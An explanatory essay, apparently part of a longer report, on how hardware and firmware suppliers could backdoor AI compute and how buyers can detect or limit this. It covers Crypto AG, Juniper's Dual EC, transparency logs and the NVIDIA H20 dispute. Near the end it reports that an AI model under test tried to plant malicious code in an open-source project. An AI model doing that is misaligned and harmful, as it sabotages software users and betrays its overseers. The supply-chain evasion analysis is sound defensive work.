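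The detection rate is the least certain number in the calculation because the tests used backdoors that were not designed to evade that particular detector. An attacker can check a backdoor with a public scanner or a commercial AI model before releasing it, and keep changing the code until it is no longer flagged. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to do this, and suggest that defenders will need private models that attackers cannot test against.

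## When the supplier itself is the adversary

A supplier can put a backdoor into its own release, either by choice or because a government compels it to. An outside attacker can test a backdoor against public scanners and still fail to get it into a release.

A malicious supplier chooses both the file *b* and the reference values *R*, so the check *H*(*b*) ∈ *R* always passes. Using a better hash function or attesting more often does not change this.

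Research on signing mostly leaves out malicious suppliers. Kalu and Davis assume that parties trust each other when they exchange software directly, and they rate signing between such parties as optional at most. A signature is still useful after a malicious file is found because it ties the file to the supplier's key, although the supplier can claim that somebody stole the key.

The argument is correct, but it assumes that the supplier can choose *b* and *R* freely, for each customer and at any time. Let customer *i* receive the file *bᵢ* and the reference values *Rᵢ*. To pass every check, the supplier needs only *H*(*bᵢ*) ∈ *Rᵢ* for each *i*. Buyers can impose further conditions:

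- *R*₁ = *R*₂ = … = *Rₙ*, so that every customer sees the same reference values
- *b* = build(*s*), where outsiders can read the source *s* and repeat the build
- *b* does not change until the buyer agrees

A file with a backdoor can satisfy all three conditions, but each one makes some ways of hiding it harder.

### The same backdoor in every copy

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Miller (2020) revealed in *‘The intelligence coup of the century’* that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. In the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded came from its machines. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until the company was liquidated in 2018.

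The weakness was in the machines' ciphers, whose output looked random but contained patterns that the NSA could work out. A customer who compared a machine with the company's specification would have found a match, because the machine worked as its designers intended.

Suspicion alone did not protect customers either. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its encryption machines had exposed its messages. According to Miller, a company representative blamed an outdated speech scrambler and insisted that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying.

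When every copy of a product contains the same backdoor, the defence is to have independent experts examine the design. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined Crypto in 1978, soon noticed weaknesses in its designs and created a much stronger cipher. The company built her cipher into 50 machines before managers put a stop to it. Equally skilled outsiders with full access to the designs might have found the weaknesses too.

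The supplier's risk grows with the number of people who look. Suppose each buyer who examines a product has a 0.1% chance of finding the backdoor in a given year. With 1,000 such buyers working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

> 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If all 1,000 rely on the same auditor, the chance is still 0.1%.

Examining a supplier's product for backdoors takes rare skills and, if the product is closed, the supplier's cooperation. Rebuilding and diverse double-compiling can show that a binary matches its source, but someone still has to understand the source. For some simple kinds of model, the undetectability theorem described earlier means that even full access to the weights would not be enough to detect a backdoor.

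### An altered copy for one customer

A supplier who wants fewer people to examine the backdoor can give it only to chosen customers. Miller reports that Crypto did a version of this, making secure models for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the NSA intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets and installed implants in their firmware. A supplier could install such implants in its own factory and then provide reference values that match the altered firmware.

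Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 servers of one model, and the supplier has altered the firmware in a few of them. An inspector picks 500 at random, reads each firmware chip with external equipment and compares the contents. If the inspector always recognises altered firmware, the chance of catching a single altered server is 500/10,000, or 5%. With *k* altered servers, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

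> 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*,

which is about 40% for *k* = 10.

| Altered servers | Chance that 500 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 40% | About 2,600 |
| 50 | 92% | About 580 |

Repeating the inspection every month with a new random sample gives a 46% chance of finding a single altered server within a year, which is poor protection if that server holds the company's encryption keys.

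Comparing the digests that all 10,000 servers report through attestation takes far less work and would immediately reveal the one that differs, provided the hardware reports accurately. But if the supplier sent the altered firmware to the whole company, all the digests would match, and the company would have to compare them with digests from other customers' servers.

A public transparency log makes that comparison routine. If other systems reject any machine whose digest is not in the log, the altered firmware's digest must be there even if the firmware runs on only one server. The log is therefore certain to contain evidence of the single altered server, which random inspection had a 5% chance of finding.

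A second digest for the same version would stand out to anyone monitoring the log if the supplier normally publishes only one, but not if it makes hundreds of customised builds. Buyers can therefore ask the supplier to give all customers the same build and to publish each file with its digest so that outsiders can examine it. The operator's own verifier should check the log, since a supplier could program its firmware to skip that check.

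A supplier can get around the log by sending every customer the same file, with a backdoor that activates only on machines with certain serial numbers. But doing so exposes the backdoor's code to every customer's analysts.

### A flaw that looks like a mistake

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a secret password log in. Another let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links companies use to connect their sites.

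The second change affected a random number generator called Dual EC. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible. At each step the generator computes

> output = x(*s*·*Q*), next *s* = x(*s*·*P*),

where x takes a point's first coordinate. Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d*·*Q*. Then

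> *d*·(*s*·*Q*) = *s*·(*d*·*Q*) = *s*·*P*,

so that person can turn one output into the next secret number and predict everything that follows. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, which means trying about 65,000 possibilities, a trivial amount of work for a computer.

Cryptographers had warned in 2007 that such a *d* might exist for the standard points. Juniper adopted Dual EC in 2008, but chose its own *Q* and said that a second generator processed the output. A team led by Stephen Checkoway found in 2016 that a programming error made ScreenOS skip the second generator. The version that introduced the error also lengthened a random value that the firewalls send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an eavesdropper enough output to attack Dual EC. In 2012 someone replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point.

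Juniper called the 2012 change unauthorised. But that change was useful only because of the earlier error, and nobody has shown publicly whether the error was deliberate. Juniper distributed the altered versions as ordinary releases, so a customer who compared their digests with Juniper's would have found that they matched.

Claims about hardware can be just as hard to settle. In 2012 two Cambridge researchers reported a backdoor in a military-grade chip, but others later attributed it to a software problem rather than sabotage.

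The best defence is to ignore intent. A buyer can require the supplier to fix any flaw that gives outsiders access, and can reject designs that are safe only if nobody knows a particular secret. Juniper could have published a procedure for generating *Q* that prevented it from choosing the value. The drawback is that buyers have to search for deliberate flaws as thoroughly as for accidental ones, and a supplier who planted five flaws loses only one each time somebody reports one. The supplier's reputation also suffers little, since every software maker issues security fixes.

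### A later signed update

A supplier can sell a clean product, let outsiders examine it, and then add a backdoor in an update. The update passes every check, and the next one can remove the backdoor.

Operators can turn off automatic updates and treat each new version as a new product. They can compare it with the previous version, try it on a few isolated machines and keep a copy of every file they install. The copies let investigators examine a version the supplier has since withdrawn. If a chip requires the owner's signature as well as the maker's, an option Caliptra supports, the supplier cannot install firmware without the operator's consent.

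Reviewing firmware updates takes a lot of work. NVIDIA's DGX B200 server has about two dozen components with updatable firmware. If each received four updates a year, the operator would have nearly 100 to review for that one model. A hostile supplier could also put the backdoor in the same update as an urgent security fix, so the operator would have to either install the update before fully reviewing it or remain vulnerable during the review.

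Refusing updates also conflicts with good attestation practice. Operators should reject reports from old firmware because attackers may have stolen its keys. But an operator who waits three months to review new firmware has to accept reports from the old version in the meantime.

### A false report from the measuring hardware

Logs, rebuilds and reviews of updates all depend on a machine reporting accurately what it runs. A supplier who makes the measuring hardware can design it to run the backdoored file *b* while signing a report that contains *H*(*b*₀), the digest of a clean file. The verifier then finds *H*(*b*₀) in *R*, so the check passes even if independent rebuilders supplied *R* and a public log contains the same digest. Outsiders can forge similar reports using the attacks on attestation keys described earlier, but a supplier can build the ability into the chip.

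The operator needs a second measurement from equipment that the supplier did not make. A technician can read a motherboard's firmware chip directly and compare the contents with the machine's report. Buying the TPM and the firmware from different companies also helps, because then no single company can falsify both the firmware and the report about it. Neither method reveals code or circuits fixed inside a GPU.

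Researchers at the University of Southern California and Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute developed an X-ray method that maps a chip's circuits without cutting it open. Early versions could only handle chips up to 12 millimetres on a side, which ruled out NVIDIA's larger Volta data-centre GPU, and they took a long time to capture fine detail. The odds in the table above would also apply to an operator who used such a method on a sample of chips.

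Fine detail matters because a hardware backdoor can be tiny. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built one from a small analogue circuit that stores a little charge each time a particular event occurs. Once fully charged, the circuit gives the attacker complete control of the system. The researchers noted that a single employee at a chip factory could add it.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

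On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator asserted that US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also reported that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. In May, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to require location checks.

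An NVIDIA spokesperson denied the allegation, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). NVIDIA later argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hostile hackers could exploit. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip designed to give officials access. Researchers found serious flaws in Clipper, and the access itself undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA distinguished such hardware from optional software that customers control.

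Neither side published evidence that an outsider could check. The regulator did not name its experts or release any code, circuit analysis or recording of suspicious traffic. A US proposal to require tracking is weak evidence that the chips already had it. NVIDIA denied the claim and argued that a backdoor would be a bad idea, but much of its firmware is closed. China could have obtained a signed report from an NVIDIA GPU that supports attestation and compared it with NVIDIA's reference values, but the check would have passed whether or not NVIDIA was telling the truth.

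Tracking came up again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Congressman Bill Foster. Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. He said NVIDIA's representatives had responded to the proposed tracking measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. In March, an industry association that includes NVIDIA had called the measures "potentially infeasible".

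Foster describes what NVIDIA could build, but some coverage did not make this clear. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, has a headline about a secret admission and an introduction stating that NVIDIA can track its chips, but the body describes only a system that NVIDIA could install. The article also repeats Bloomberg's 2018 allegation that China had tiny spying components planted in Supermicro's servers. Nobody has produced technical evidence for that story, and British and US agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon.

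On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud providers outside the US that rent out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their GPUs for US government audits. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, it had been largely optional before the announcement.

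Fleet Intelligence shows that a supplier under pressure from its government can make monitoring a condition of doing business. It is not a backdoor, because customers know it is there, and it does not contradict NVIDIA's denial of remote control. The Chip Security Act could go further. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections. The strictest option Newsroom America describes would make the GPU itself signal its location.

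On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to let three export-control bills join the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the act required the government to ensure that the act's security mechanisms did not introduce exploitable flaws. The draft postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until a feasibility study was complete. CSIS still warned that a poorly calibrated law could erode trust in American chips.

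The public evidence gives foreign buyers reason to expect that US law may one day require NVIDIA to add functions they do not want, but it does not show that the H20 had a backdoor.

### What buyers can do besides measuring

Large buyers can demand access to source code and have outsiders audit it. Britain did this with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre that Huawei paid for examined the source code of Huawei's products for the British government. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the centre could not yet confirm that the code it reviewed was what ran in British networks, because Huawei's builds were not repeatable. Source access therefore gives much less assurance without reproducible builds. The centre also found serious defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.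 Such an audit takes years and a large staff, and few buyers of GPU servers have a government's bargaining power.

Buying from several suppliers helps only if the operator combines their products in the right way. Suppose each of two suppliers has an independent 5% chance of being hostile. If both handle all the operator's data and either could leak it, the chance of exposure rises to

> 1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%.

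If two suppliers each have an independent 5% chance of being hostile, an attack that requires both to be hostile has a 0.05² = 0.25% chance of succeeding. Researchers at University College London designed cryptographic hardware on this principle. It splits secret operations among chips from separate supply chains and stays secure as long as at least one chip is uncompromised. An operator could use this design to protect signing keys, but running a large language model this way would be much harder. Using GPUs from two makers also limits the damage from a kill switch, but the operator must maintain software for both.

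Limits on outgoing traffic make it harder for a backdoor to send out what it steals. Unusual outgoing traffic also led the UK AI Security Institute to discover in July 2026 that an AI model under test had tried to place malicious code in an open-source project, as its *Incident Report* describes.

Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic protects large files better than small ones. At one megabit per second, copying a 500-gigabyte model out of a data centre would take about 46 days, but copying a 256-bit encryption key would be almost instant. The supplier may also need a connection for updates, remote attestation or location checks, and a backdoor could use that connection too. Operators can reduce this risk by running the verifier locally and fetching updates through a separate machine, but a kill switch on a timer would still work because it needs no connection.

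### Whether the cost deters a state

These measures may make a supplier's attack too costly to attempt. If the attack is worth *G* to the supplier, and discovery, with probability *p*, would cost it *L*, the attack pays only when

> *G* > *p* × *L*.

Public logs and outside audits raise *p*. For a company that sells worldwide, *L* could be most of its business. NVIDIA made a similar argument when it said that a kill switch would do irreparable harm to US economic and security interests. The argument is persuasive for a commercial supplier acting on its own behalf, especially if the backdoor would be in every copy of a widely examined product.

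The opposing view is that a state may value the intelligence far more than the company's sales, and that if it compels the supplier, the company bears most of the loss. The state can also keep *p* low by choosing a flaw that looks like a mistake and using it against only a handful of targets. Juniper's customers still have no public proof of who was responsible. The spying at Crypto AG made a profit and continued for decades despite repeated suspicions.

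The second view is stronger when a state wants to attack a few valuable targets. Buyers' measures can still force the state to use narrower attacks, wait longer or risk exposing a method it wants to reuse, but a patient enough state can accept these limits and risks.

The Soviet Union and China avoided surveillance through Crypto AG's machines by never buying them. An AI operator that regards a supplier's government as its adversary can likewise avoid that supplier for its most sensitive work, but it may have to accept slower chips, and the alternative supplier's government could pose the same risk.
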